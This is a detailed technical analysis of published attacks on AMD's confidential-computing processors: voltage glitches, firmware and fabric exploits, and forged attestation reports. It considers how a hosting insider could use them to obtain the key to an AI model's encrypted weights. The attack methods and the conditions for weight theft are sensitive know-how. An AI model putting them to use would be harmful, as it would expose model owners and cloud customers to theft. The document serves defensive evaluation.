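### Endorsement keys for every firmware version

With the same access to the secure processor, the team extracted the secrets from which all three chips derive their endorsement keys, and then computed the keys. This result lasts longer than control of one server. On Zen 3, the team also had to defeat the scheme that ties the key to the firmware version.

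That scheme relies on a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each firmware component has a version number *v* between 0 and 255. For a single component, the ROM program starts from a secret *s*₂₅₅, which it derives from the root seed, and computes

*s*ᵥ = SHA-384 applied (255 − *v*) times to *s*₂₅₅.

The chip passes on only the values for the current firmware version and below. Firmware with version number 10 receives a secret that the chip has hashed 245 times. An attacker who steals this secret can hash it again to get the secret for version 9, but cannot reverse a hash to get the secret for version 11. If version 10 has a flaw, AMD can release version 11, and customers can then refuse reports signed with the old key. The real scheme repeats this procedure for several components in turn.

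The ROM program reads the version number from a label on the firmware, and only the signature protects that label from forgery. After a successful glitch, attackers can sign their own firmware and label it version 255. The chip then applies no hashes and gives them *s*₂₅₅, from which they can compute the secret for every lower version. Buhren and Krachenfels derived valid endorsement keys for their Zen 3 chip for every possible combination of firmware versions, including versions that AMD had not yet released. A firmware update still changes the chip's endorsement key, but an attacker who has this secret can calculate the new one.

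AMD had also begun to encrypt its firmware on Zen 3, which made the scheme harder to study. The team used the glitch to get the decryption key, then read the firmware that derives the endorsement keys.

To prove that they had the keys, the researchers used them to sign the title of their paper and published the signatures. Anyone can download the corresponding public keys from AMD's servers and check the signatures. This is strong evidence because only the holder of a private key can produce its signatures, and AMD certifies that the key belongs to one of its chips. The signatures let outsiders confirm the extraction without repeating the attack, but they do not confirm the reported times or success rates. Buhren and colleagues had used the same method in 2019.

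Extracting a chip's keys takes only one successful attack, whereas reading memory through altered firmware takes a glitch each time the server starts. The chip also does not have to be in the host's data centre, since an attacker could buy one and use its keys against VMs on other machines.

### From the test bench to a data centre

The researchers ran all these tests in a laboratory, on hardware they controlled, so they did not have to get past any data-centre security. They used one model of motherboard, which did not officially support the Zen 3 processor, although the secure processor started on it. Buhren and Krachenfels acknowledge that a modern data centre's access controls and round-the-clock surveillance would make it harder to tamper with the server that runs a customer's VM.

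The team ran its own code and extracted endorsement keys on all three generations of chip, but demonstrated decrypting VM memory on Zen 2, which does not support SEV-SNP. They argue that the same attack applies to SEV-SNP because it has a similar debugging command, which the secure processor's firmware also controls. This inference is reasonable, since the extra protections in SEV-SNP constrain the hypervisor and not the secure processor, but the evidence for key extraction on Zen 3 is more direct.

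The experiment did not involve an AI model or a GPU. If a confidential VM holds decrypted weights or the data key in its main memory, the debugging command would expose them like any other data. The study does not report how quickly a host could copy memory this way, which matters for the weights but hardly for the much smaller key. The experiment provides no evidence about weights in a GPU's own memory, which AMD's secure processor does not encrypt.

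Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV cannot adequately protect data from "insider attackers, such as rogue administrators". For the attack on memory, their evidence supports this only if the administrator or an accomplice can physically handle the server, because the glitch cannot be carried out remotely. This still contradicts AMD's 2016 statement about malicious administrators at cloud data centres, which made no exception for physical access.

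AMD acknowledged the findings when the researchers reported them but gave no official statement for the paper. It later said publicly that the need for physical access limited the real-world risk, but the researchers disputed this, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Shen and Qin also place fault injection outside confidential computing's standard threat model because it usually requires opening the server's case, but they call it a highly potent attack.

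### Later fault attacks and newer chips

A year later the Berlin group showed that an attacker could cause the same error without a voltage glitch. In *EM-Fault It Yourself*, Kühnapfel, Buhren and colleagues (2022) used short electromagnetic pulses on a Ryzen 5 2600, a desktop processor from the Zen+ generation. The pulses made the secure processor accept a false key in 2,206 of 10,000 attempts, or 22%. On the same chip, the group's voltage glitch succeeded in 98 of 20,000 attempts, or 0.49%. Each attempt took less than four seconds, so the electromagnetic method could be expected to succeed within a minute.

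This method is less suited to an insider than its success rate suggests. The equipment cost about €6,900 and included a motorised frame to position the probe. The researchers also had to remove the processor's metal heat spreader and clean off the solder beneath it, which is much harder to do unnoticed than attaching a small board. They still had to control the chip's supply voltage, because the pulses had no effect at the normal voltage. The result matters mainly for defence, because if AMD protected only the voltage supply against interference, an attacker could still try to disturb the same comparison by other means.

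Many laptops and desktop computers use a firmware TPM, a program on the secure processor that stores secrets such as the key to an encrypted disk. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the voltage glitch to extract the secret that protects this store. They completed the attack on one Zen 2 and two Zen 3 processors, including one in a Lenovo laptop. Their equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, they needed two to three hours of physical access to attack a new device.

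The chip's secret never changes, so an attacker has to glitch each chip only once. Afterwards, Jacob and colleagues could read the flash chip again and recover the TPM's current contents in about 15 minutes. They point out that someone could extract the secret before a laptop reaches its user. Even if an inspection finds no extra hardware in a machine, someone may therefore have extracted its secrets earlier, and the same reasoning applies to a server's root seed.

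The study also shows why a laptop is easier to defend than a rented server. The attack defeated Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption in its default setting, which relied entirely on the TPM. A user who adds a long passphrase keeps some protection, because the passphrase is not stored in the chip. Jacob and colleagues estimate that even with the TPM broken, a 20-character password would take about two years to guess, compared with half a second for a four-digit PIN. A cloud server has to restart without anyone there to type a passphrase, so a KMS has to rely on the chip's evidence.

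AMD rated this vulnerability's severity "High". Its bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, lists Ryzen products from Zen 1 to Zen 3 as affected and says that an attacker needs specialised hardware and physical access. Jacob and colleagues expected no effective repair for existing chips and thought a hardware fix could come no earlier than the next generation. Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit* noted at the time that they did not report whether Zen 4, which was already on sale, was vulnerable.

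An AMD security bulletin from August 2025, copied by Vulners as *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), describes a voltage attack on the Ryzen 8600G, a Zen 4 desktop processor. Vulners gives the title of the researchers' own report as "Code Execution on Zen 4 PSP using Voltage Fault Injection". AMD responded that such attacks fall outside its threat model. The bulletin gives much less detail than the Berlin papers, but it is evidence that the move to Zen 4 did not by itself end this kind of attack.

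Nobody appears to have published a fault-injection test, a measured success rate or an extracted endorsement key for a Zen 4 server processor or any Zen 5 processor. The desktop result makes it plausible that Zen 4 Epyc chips have the same weakness, but server chips may have different protections.

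## What a stolen endorsement key can falsely prove

Anyone who has a chip's endorsement key can sign an attestation report on an ordinary computer, even one without an AMD processor. The report can falsely convince a remote customer that a genuine AMD chip with approved firmware has started a protected VM from approved code. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded from their key extraction that a valid signature no longer proves that a report comes from an authentic AMD system, and that customers should regard SEV's attestation as broken on Zen 1, 2 and 3 server chips.

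The secure processor encrypts each VM's memory with a separate random key, so a stolen endorsement key can't decrypt a VM already running on an uncompromised server. The thief instead has to trick a person or program into sending secrets to the wrong place. How long the stolen key remains useful for this depends on how the chip produces it.

### One key for the life of the chip

On processors that support only SEV and SEV-ES, the endorsement key is called the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The chip computes it from a secret that the manufacturer permanently set in the chip's fuses, and firmware updates do not change the key.

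A customer could demand a minimum firmware version, but Buhren and colleagues pointed out that only the SEV firmware enforced this minimum, and altered firmware can report any version. AMD could make its chips reject all old firmware, but a customer could not confirm remotely that a particular chip had received this change. One flaw in one old firmware version was therefore enough to make a chip's attestation permanently untrustworthy.

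Buhren and colleagues sent AMD the keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the certificates. Two years later, Buhren and Krachenfels wrote that the CEK could not be revoked.

### Four firmware versions in a hash chain

SEV-SNP's firmware-dependent key is called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to Shen and Qin, the newer chips also keep the old CEK so that they can run older kinds of SEV virtual machine.

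A smaller version of its hash chain shows which attackers the version check stops. Suppose that a chip has one firmware component, that its version number can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and that H is a hash function. The chip computes a secret *s*₄ from its root seed, and then

*s*₃ = H(*s*₄)
*s*₂ = H(*s*₃)
*s*₁ = H(*s*₂).

Each secret produces a different signing key, which we can call *k*₁ to *k*₄. AMD issues a separate certificate for each one.

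While version 2 is installed, the chip gives the firmware *s*₂ but not *s*₃ or *s*₄. An attacker who exploited a flaw in version 2 to steal *s*₂ could hash it once to get *s*₁, but to get *s*₃ they would have to find the input that hashes to *s*₂. The real secrets are 48 bytes long, which allows 2³⁸⁴ possible values, far too many to try.

AMD fixes the flaw in version 3, and the model owner stops accepting anything older. The attacker can still write "version 3" in a forged report, but lacks the version 3 key and has to sign with *k*₂. That signature fails when the owner checks it against AMD's certificate for version 3. The version check therefore works even if the firmware reports a false version.

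| Secret the attacker has | Versions they can impersonate | Minimum version that stops them |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | 1 | 2 |
| *s*₂ | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| *s*₃ | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |
| *s*₄ or the root seed | All four | None |

Buhren and Krachenfels used the voltage glitch to obtain the real chip's equivalent of *s*₄. If a customer insists on the newest firmware, an attacker with that secret can send them a forged report with the newest version number and a matching signature.

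AMD deliberately designed the secrets so that older ones can be derived from newer ones. A host can tell the firmware to report a lower version than the one installed, so the host stays compatible with customers who still expect the old number. enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, a vendor documentation page, adds that the design lets customers carry secrets over from a previous version to the current one.

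The real scheme uses four version numbers, each from 0 to 255. They cover the boot loader, the secure processor's operating system, the SEV firmware and the microcode, which is low-level code for the main processor. That allows 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The chip runs through the hash chain for each component in turn, so someone who steals the secret of an old boot loader can combine it with any version numbers for the later components. Buhren and Krachenfels do not consider this a vulnerability, because the old boot loader's number still appears in the report and the boot loader has more privileges than the components loaded after it. Customers still have to set a minimum version for every component, because a rule that checked only the SEV firmware's number would miss the outdated boot loader.

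### A version number in place of the firmware

The versioned key depends on the version number in the firmware's label, but not on what the firmware does. Only AMD's signature links that number to particular firmware, so by bypassing the signature check, the glitch let the researchers label their own program version 255.

AMD's certificate can't reveal the substitution. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes each certificate as covering one physical processor and a set of authentic AMD firmware, but AMD issues it for a chip and a list of version numbers without inspecting what the chip is running at the time.

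Buhren and Krachenfels proposed replacing the version number with a hash of the firmware, as in an industry scheme called DICE. An attacker's altered firmware has a different hash from AMD's, so the chip would give it a different secret. AMD would never have certified the key derived from that secret, so a customer would reject anything signed with it.

This would be less convenient to operate. Every update, even one unrelated to security, would produce a new key, and hosts could no longer report an older version for compatibility. Shen and Qin add that AMD couldn't release several builds under one security version number. They suggest a smaller change, adding to the calculation the public key that the chip used to check the firmware. The glitch attack replaces AMD's public key with the attacker's, so this change should also leave the attacker with uncertified signing keys.

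Neither change would protect a chip once someone had read its root seed, as Shen and Qin later did on a Zen 3 server processor using only software. With the seed and the public details of AMD's firmware, an attacker could repeat the calculation outside the chip and get the certified keys. Either change would also require new processors, because the calculation begins in a ROM program that cannot be changed.

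### Using a key from a chip bought elsewhere

The second attack that Buhren and Krachenfels describe forges attestation. The attacker needs physical access only to a chip outside the customer's server, and can work on it at home. The attack can succeed even when the customer's server has up-to-date firmware and no extra hardware.

The idea goes back to two attacks that Buhren and colleagues proposed against older SEV in 2019. In one, "Fake SEV", a dishonest provider presents the identity and certificates of a chip whose key it has stolen. The customer's checks pass, so the customer sends the decryption key for an encrypted disk. The provider uses it to decrypt the disk and starts the VM without any protection, and the customer cannot tell.

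The researchers suggested that a provider might do this simply to save money. An ordinary host can keep a single copy of memory pages that are identical across several VMs, but SEV prevents this by encrypting each VM differently. A dishonest provider could charge extra for SEV while saving the memory that real SEV would use.

The migration attack targets a VM that is already running on a genuine, protected server. Cloud providers regularly move VMs between machines, and most customers have to allow this if they want their service to survive a hardware failure. The attacker uses the host's management tools to request a move and presents the stolen key as the destination's identity. The original server's secure processor checks the certificates, accepts the destination and exports the VM's memory in a form the attacker can decrypt.

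This requires a key from the same processor generation as the server, and the host's certificate authority may also have to sign for the supposed destination. An outsider would struggle to get that signature, but Buhren and Krachenfels note that getting one for a new server is a normal part of an administrator's job.

On older SEV, an attacker with a stolen key deceives the original server's secure processor during migration. That attack does not carry over unchanged to SEV-SNP, which can assign migration to a migration agent, a separate VM that can obtain the key to the exported memory. The customer has to trust this agent, so the attestation report includes its measurement. In the 2021 scenario, the attacker uses the stolen key to forge a report so that the customer accepts a malicious agent, which can then decrypt the memory of the customer's VM.

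The published evidence is much stronger for the theft of the keys than for their use.

| Step | Older SEV | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a chip's endorsement key | Demonstrated on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Demonstrated on Zen 3, for every firmware version |
| Make a signature that AMD's certificate confirms | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Obtain a customer's secrets with a false identity | Proposed in 2019 | Argued in 2021 |
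| Decrypt a VM's memory through migration | Proposed in 2019; Buhren later cited proof-of-concept code | Argued in 2021 |

The researchers signed the title of their paper, but the same key can sign any message and AMD publishes the format of its reports, so forging a report would take little more work. Getting a real customer's system to act on the forged report is less certain, because that system may have other checks. TechRadar reported Buhren's claim that the code could extract a VM's memory inside a data centre with the key from another processor, and took the glitch to extend this to every AMD processor that supported SEV. That is reasonable for older SEV on Zen 2, but on SEV-SNP the attacker would also need the malicious migration agent.

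### AMD's reply and Buhren's answer

AMD responded in 2021 that this was not a remote attack, Windows Central reported in *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*. An AMD spokesperson had told the news site The Register that the attacker needed physical access to the server, according to TechRadar's *AMD hardware security tricks can be bypassed with a shock of electricity*.

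Buhren answered that an administrator could buy a processor, extract its keys and use them against systems in the data centre. Buhren thought this made the attack much more dangerous because "no physical tampering with machines in the data center is required". Buhren also told TechRadar that new firmware would not help.

AMD was right that extracting a chip's key with a voltage glitch requires handling the chip, but its reply doesn't address how the key can be used afterwards. A data centre's guards and cameras can't stop an employee from buying a processor and extracting its key at home. A remote administrator who never enters the building is therefore as much of a concern for forged reports as a technician with physical access to the servers.

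The two sides did not resolve the disagreement. In March 2022 AMD told TechRadar (*There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors*) that it would not comment on whether attackers could exploit the vulnerability remotely, or on its plans for future processors. A year later, commenting on the related attack on firmware TPMs, AMD told Tom's Hardware that physical attacks were typically outside the scope of a processor's security design, and that it was developing hardware protections for future products. Neither reply addresses the use of a key taken from one chip against a customer whose work runs on another.

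AMD has since become more willing to repair faults that it considers out of scope. Its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, describes a way to run unauthorised code on the secure processors of Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips. The attack requires physical access, and AMD places it outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but the company had already released mitigations for the main server products in November and December 2025. The bulletin doesn't mention stolen endorsement keys, but it shows that concern about the secure processor extends to the newer server generations.

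The bulletin also shows the weakness of tying a key to a version number. AMD says the Zen 3 update left the boot loader's version number unchanged and tells customers to look for a flag in the platform information instead. If the other version numbers also stayed the same, the chip's endorsement key did too. In that case, anyone who had extracted the key before the update could set the flag in a forged report and sign it.

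### From a forged report to the key for the weights

Nobody has published an experiment in which a forged AMD report obtained the key to an AI model's weights. The closest precedent is Fake SEV, in which the customer hands over the key to an encrypted disk. Encrypted weights are also a large file with a separate key, so the same reasoning applies under certain conditions.

Take an insider at the host who can copy the encrypted weights from storage and connect to the model owner's KMS. Suppose that:

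1. The insider has the endorsement key of a real AMD chip, for a firmware version that the KMS accepts.
2. The KMS decides whether to release the data key from the attestation report alone.
3. The KMS accepts any genuine chip of that processor generation.
4. The KMS has received no notice that the chip's key is compromised.

An insider with a stolen endorsement key can therefore get the data key from the KMS. They can put an approved loader's measurement in the forged report, because the measurement isn't secret and the host has the loader's files. They can also include the KMS's fresh random number, since they create the report on the spot. The KMS encrypts the data key with the public key in the report, and the insider holds the matching private key. They can then decrypt the weights on any computer.

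The first condition has been shown to hold for Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server chips. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic comes close to meeting the next two, because its KMS checks the report's signature and the loader's measurement, and the design doesn't limit release to particular chips. A company that builds on the design could easily add such a limit, so the conclusion applies to this kind of KMS and may not hold for the one a particular AI company runs.

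Raising the minimum firmware version blocks an insider who has only the secret for an older version, but not one who has the root seed. With this approach, the KMS can exclude the second insider only by rejecting the whole processor generation. AMD uses a separate root key for each generation, so a KMS that trusts only Zen 5 certificates will reject every report signed with a Zen 3 key. This protection lasts until someone extracts a key from a Zen 5 chip.

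If the KMS releases the key only to listed processors, a chip that the insider bought elsewhere is useless. The insider would need the endorsement key from a listed chip, but the host's own technicians may be able to reach those chips. The model owner also needs a source for the list, and one proposal was for the cloud provider to keep it. According to TechRadar, Buhren confirmed in 2022 that this would work against remote use of stolen keys, but added that it did not fix the original attack and that customers would have to trust the provider.

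A KMS could also insist on the provider's own signing key, which SEV-SNP offers as an alternative to the chip's. Providers request the certificates and hash chains for these keys from AMD, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). enclaive says that AMD's key service maintains separate seeds for each enrolled provider. A processor bought from a shop would not have the provider's key. But according to Shen and Qin, a provider uses the chip's versioned key to protect its own key on the way to the chip, so the provider's key is only as secure as the chip's. An insider who extracted the secrets of a chip in the provider's fleet might be able to get both keys.

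If the KMS receives a revocation notice for a chip's stolen key, it can refuse that chip. The notice has to cover the chip at every firmware version, because someone with the root seed can switch to another version's key. Detecting the theft is harder, because the original key still works after it is copied. TechRadar reported in 2022 that nobody could tell which key an attacker had compromised until the attacker abused it. For a model owner, the first abuse might be the theft of the weights.

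Besides the report, the KMS could require evidence that can't be produced with the endorsement key, such as approval from an employee of the model owner who is expecting a new server. This blocks the theft only if the insider can't supply that evidence too. If the hosting company supplies it, for example by confirming that a request came from its own data centre, the company can still lie, and so can an employee who controls the system that sends the confirmation.

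An outsider who buys a processor and extracts its key still lacks the encrypted weights and may have no connection to the KMS. Staff at the host may have both through their ordinary work. A stolen endorsement key is therefore most useful to the people confidential computing is supposed to exclude, and they can use it without touching the model owner's server.

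## Experiments with a malicious host using software alone

A remote administrator can't attach a circuit board to a server, but can often replace its firmware. Servers commonly contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine and rewrite its firmware remotely. In 2021 the Berlin researchers had to disturb a Zen 3 server chip's voltage to get the secrets behind its endorsement keys. By April 2026 Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had obtained the root seed of a Zen 3 server chip with software alone, using the BMC to install their firmware.

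### The root seed of a Zen 3 chip

Shen and Qin tested Epyc 7413 processors. They assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, and who can rewrite the flash chip on the motherboard. A remote administrator with broad rights fits this description, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand attacks by such a person. The attacker needs no equipment apart from the server.

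The attack begins with MilanLaunchy, a technique that runs unauthorised code on the secure processor. It is named after Milan, AMD's code name for Zen 3 server chips. On Zen 3, AMD's signature covered the encrypted form of a firmware program, so the signature check couldn't detect interference with the decryption. AMD had listed this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, and nobody had shown publicly that an attacker could exploit it.

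A second technique, BadFuse, uses this access to recover the root seed, which the chip stores in fuses. Shen and Qin confirmed that the chip blocks all reads of these fuses once the ROM program has finished with them. But it did not block writes, and they found two ways to learn the seed by writing to the fuses. Both permanently alter the chip. One changes the seed itself, so the chip should fail attestation afterwards, but the attacker keeps a working copy of the original seed.

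An attacker with the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, as the Berlin group could after the voltage glitch. AMD responded to that group that the attacker must physically handle the hardware, but this doesn't apply to Shen and Qin's attack.

### Returning a patched server to old firmware

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin published on 12 May, describes MilanLaunchy as a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021. AMD says the attack is not possible on server firmware from release MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

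That is true of a server running the newer firmware, but the attacker can choose which firmware the server runs. Shen and Qin point out that AMD can't change the ROM program and that Zen 3 chips don't refuse older boot loaders. An administrator can therefore put the old firmware back on a patched server and use the flaw.

AMD's 2021 update protects customers by raising the boot loader's version number, so a server that goes back to the old firmware receives only the secret for the lowest version. The hash chain of versioned keys prevents the attacker from calculating newer secrets from it. Shen and Qin consider this an effective defence against MilanLaunchy used alone, as long as customers reject the old version. BadFuse defeats this defence by recovering the root seed.

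Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. AMD replied on 29 April, in a message they print in an appendix, that an internal expert believed no action was necessary. The expert reasoned that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. This reasoning is unconvincing because the 2021 update did not make MilanLaunchy impossible on every server. The update relies on the version number to make MilanLaunchy harmless, and BadFuse makes the version number useless.

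Updating the firmware also doesn't help if someone has already extracted the seed, because the seed stays the same for the life of the chip. A model owner can't tell from a report whether this has happened, and even a server that has run current firmware for years could have run the old version for a few hours.

The result also weakens the defence of releasing keys only to a list of approved processors. If the listed processors are Zen 3 chips, an administrator could extract a seed from one of them without entering the building.

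Shen and Qin demonstrated MilanLaunchy and BadFuse only on Zen 3 chips. They examined AMD's firmware and found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the decrypted program, which blocks MilanLaunchy. They recommend write protection for the fuses in future chips, and note that AMD had already designed an error check for the seed but left it switched off.

People who don't use attestation have less protection from MilanLaunchy, because no remote party checks which firmware their machine started. An attacker could implant code beneath the operating system before a machine reaches its user. AMD's bulletin also lists a range of Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which Shen and Qin say lack versioned keys. AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the flash chip for these processors.

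### Misdirecting the secure processor

Other researchers interfered with the secure processor's work without attacking the signing key. A modern server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric. It carries each read or write to main memory or to a device such as a GPU. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some of the routes, because it knows which devices are present. Neither AMD nor its customers trust that firmware, but the secure processor depends on the same network.

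The secure processor uses the network to fill in the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirected those writes so that they never reached the table. The secure processor continued as if it had set up the table correctly, but the entries were blank, so the hypervisor could access memory that belonged to a VM.

Using the Fabricked attack, three researchers from ETH Zurich could read and change a victim's memory. They also enabled debugging on a VM whose owner had forbidden it and forged attestation reports. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware but no physical access. AMD had protected the routes to main memory against changes, but the firmware could still change the routes for devices, and the chip gave those priority, contrary to its documentation. The team confirmed the attack on Zen 5, according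 to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

*Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, describes a related attack that sends the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, which in the tests was a graphics card. The team believes the secure processor reads the table back to check it, and the card could return the expected values. Start-up then finished without errors, although part of the real table was still uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

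The researchers tested one Epyc 9135, a Zen 5 chip, and read and wrote a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attack still worked with ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. It exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, so AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop it. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable but could not change the start-up firmware on those machines to test this.

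In a second test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one, so the malicious VM's attestation reports contained the harmless VM's measurement. This matters more to a model owner than the debugging result, because a KMS would accept the malicious VM as an approved loader and send it the data key, without the attacker having to decrypt another VM's memory.

*Mior* calls the attack software-only, although it needs a suitable device in the server. A remote administrator couldn't install one, but AI servers already contain GPUs and network cards that use the same kind of connection, so the requirement is less of an obstacle there than on servers without such hardware.

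Both attacks happen while the server is setting up SEV-SNP. As with the voltage glitch, an insider would have to prepare the server before the customer's VM starts. This requires control of both the start-up firmware and the hypervisor, which a host could assign to different employees.

### Attacks that need only the hypervisor

Some attacks don't require altered start-up firmware, so the host can't prevent them by separating those two roles. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *BREAKFAST* that the hypervisor could change the addresses of devices inside the processor. This let them make the secure processor write values of their choice, fake attestation and enable debugging on confidential VMs. AMD (2026) credits the same three researchers with reporting two flaws and warns that one of the flaws could allow unauthorised code to run on the secure processor of Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips.

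*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) exploits the processor's caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. A change that a VM has just made may be in a cache but not yet in main memory. The researchers made the secure processor ignore the caches and read out-of-date values from main memory, which let them read and write inside a VM that had passed attestation.

AMD rates this flaw as less serious than the paper suggests. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives it a medium severity score of 4.0 out of 10 and lists a loss of integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to data, but no loss of confidentiality. AMD also says the attack depends on precise timing, whereas the researchers report that it always succeeds. The demonstrated ability to read memory matters more to a model owner, since a thief wants to copy the weights and has little reason to alter them.

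Two earlier attacks affected even more processors. *RMPocalypse* (2025) reports that an attack on the same ownership table compromised every generation of chip with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin trace it to poor coordination between the main processor cores and the secure processor during the table's setup. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, affects Zen 1 to Zen 5. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, a malicious host can manipulate a VM's stack pointer, which holds the location of a program's temporary data, and this can let the host run its own code inside the VM. The researchers, from the German security institute CISPA, demonstrated attacks on the remote-login program OpenSSH and on RSA cryptographic keys.

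### Leaks from the processor

*SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that reads data without changing anything in the VM. An AMD processor finds data quickly in a cache by predicting the data's position from a short hash of its address. When two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly use the wrong data before correcting the mistake. Researchers exploited this in 2025, and AMD released defences. *SKYFALL* shows that the same problem affects addresses inside the processor that those defences did not fully cover.

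When the hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, the processor has already copied part of the VM's saved state into the cache. The attacker can then recover the contents of the VM's registers, according to The Hacker News. The team also extracted a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but made this easier by altering the VM to pause while the key was in the registers. The researchers say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through an unaltered VM. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that SKYFALL can leak a key more strongly than the claim that an insider could easily find one in a customer's system.

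This kind of leak is better suited to stealing the short data key than the weights. The Hacker News reports that SKYFALL's access to the VM's main memory is more limited.

AMD treats SKYFALL as a vulnerability, but SEV-SNP's threat model excludes some side-channel leaks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who spied on VMs through the features that divide cache and memory bandwidth between programs. AMD considers their techniques out of scope, even though a malicious hypervisor carries them out. A study called PowerHooK recovered parts of an encryption key from measurements of the processor's power use. AMD regards this as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

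Hosts can also learn from the encrypted memory. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) used the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages to work out the pages' contents. AMD's newer chips offer ciphertext hiding, which defends against attacks that depend on reading the encrypted data. A model owner who relies on SEV-SNP still has to write the loader so that its timing and memory use reveal as little as possible about the key.

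The following table compares the main software attacks on AMD's confidential VMs. The fix dates are when AMD released or planned to release each fix, and a host may install it later.

| Attack | Chips tested or affected | Control the attacker needs | Main result | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Zen 3 | Hypervisor and firmware | Root seed; forged reports for any version | 2021 update for MilanLaunchy; no action on BadFuse |
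| RMPocalypse | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Loss of SEV-SNP's protection | Firmware update; attack public in October 2025 |
| StackWarp | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Attacker's code runs inside the VM | Microcode update; attack public in January 2026 |
| Fabricked | Zen 5 tested; fixes cover Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor and firmware | Memory access; forged reports | Firmware update; attack public in April 2026 |
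| BreakFAST | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Debugging access; forged reports | November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Memory access | November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Zen 5 tested; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Hypervisor, firmware and an attached device | Memory access; forged reports | SEV firmware in August 2026; platform firmware due in December |
| SKYFALL | Epyc server processors | Hypervisor | Register contents and a test key | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware due in November |

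### When a minimum version is enough

AMD can repair most of these flaws on existing chips, which it cannot do for the 2021 glitch. The routing attacks exploit settings and checks that AMD can correct in later firmware. When AMD also raises the firmware's version number, the model owner can reject any server that still runs the older firmware.

AMD's bulletin on the BreakFAST flaws lists the minimum versions customers should require in attestation reports: 12 for the boot loader on Zen 4, 2 for the secure processor's operating system on Zen 5, and 29 for the SEV firmware on Zen 3.

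Checking the firmware version works against these attacks because they falsify less of the report than someone with a stolen root seed can. In the Mior experiment, the chip's own secure processor signed the report. The measurement was false because the researchers had copied it from another VM, but the attack did not give them the key for a newer firmware version. Requiring the latest firmware should therefore exclude a server that is still vulnerable to Mior, though not a thief who has the root seed.

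Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables that a host gives a VM to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, and the VM's measurement does not cover them. A malicious host could therefore use them to insert code into the VM's operating system while the measurement stays correct. Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't address this weakness, so the model owner has to prevent the attack in the VM's own software.

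Even a reliable version number helps only after AMD has fixed the flaw and the host has installed the fix. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and it became public the following April. An insider who found the same flaw before AMD released a fix could have used it to steal weights from a server with the newest firmware. The model owner's checks would have passed, and a later update could not have recovered the weights.

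Distribution causes the next delay. AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, which turn it into updates for their own machines, and the host then has to test and install them. In mid-November 2026 the details of Mior were public, but AMD did not plan to give server makers the platform firmware until December. A model owner would have had to either raise the minimum version to one that hosts could not yet install, and stop serving from those machines, or keep the old minimum and accept a known risk.

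This is a routine part of running the system. The table lists eight disclosures between October 2025 and November 2026, roughly one every seven weeks. With all the fixes installed, the published attacks that read memory or forge reports should no longer work on Zen 4 and Zen 5. But a model owner who plans to keep the same weights on rented servers for a year should expect researchers to find more flaws in that time, and an insider may find some of them first.

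### Comparable evidence on Intel TDX

Most of these experiments concern AMD, but Intel's confidential VMs have also failed against a malicious hypervisor. *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) attacked both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX by sending false interrupts. An interrupt makes a processor pause its current task and run a short program to handle an event. By timing these interrupts, the hypervisor could make a VM run such a program at the wrong moment and change the VM's data or behaviour, which broke both its secrecy and its integrity.

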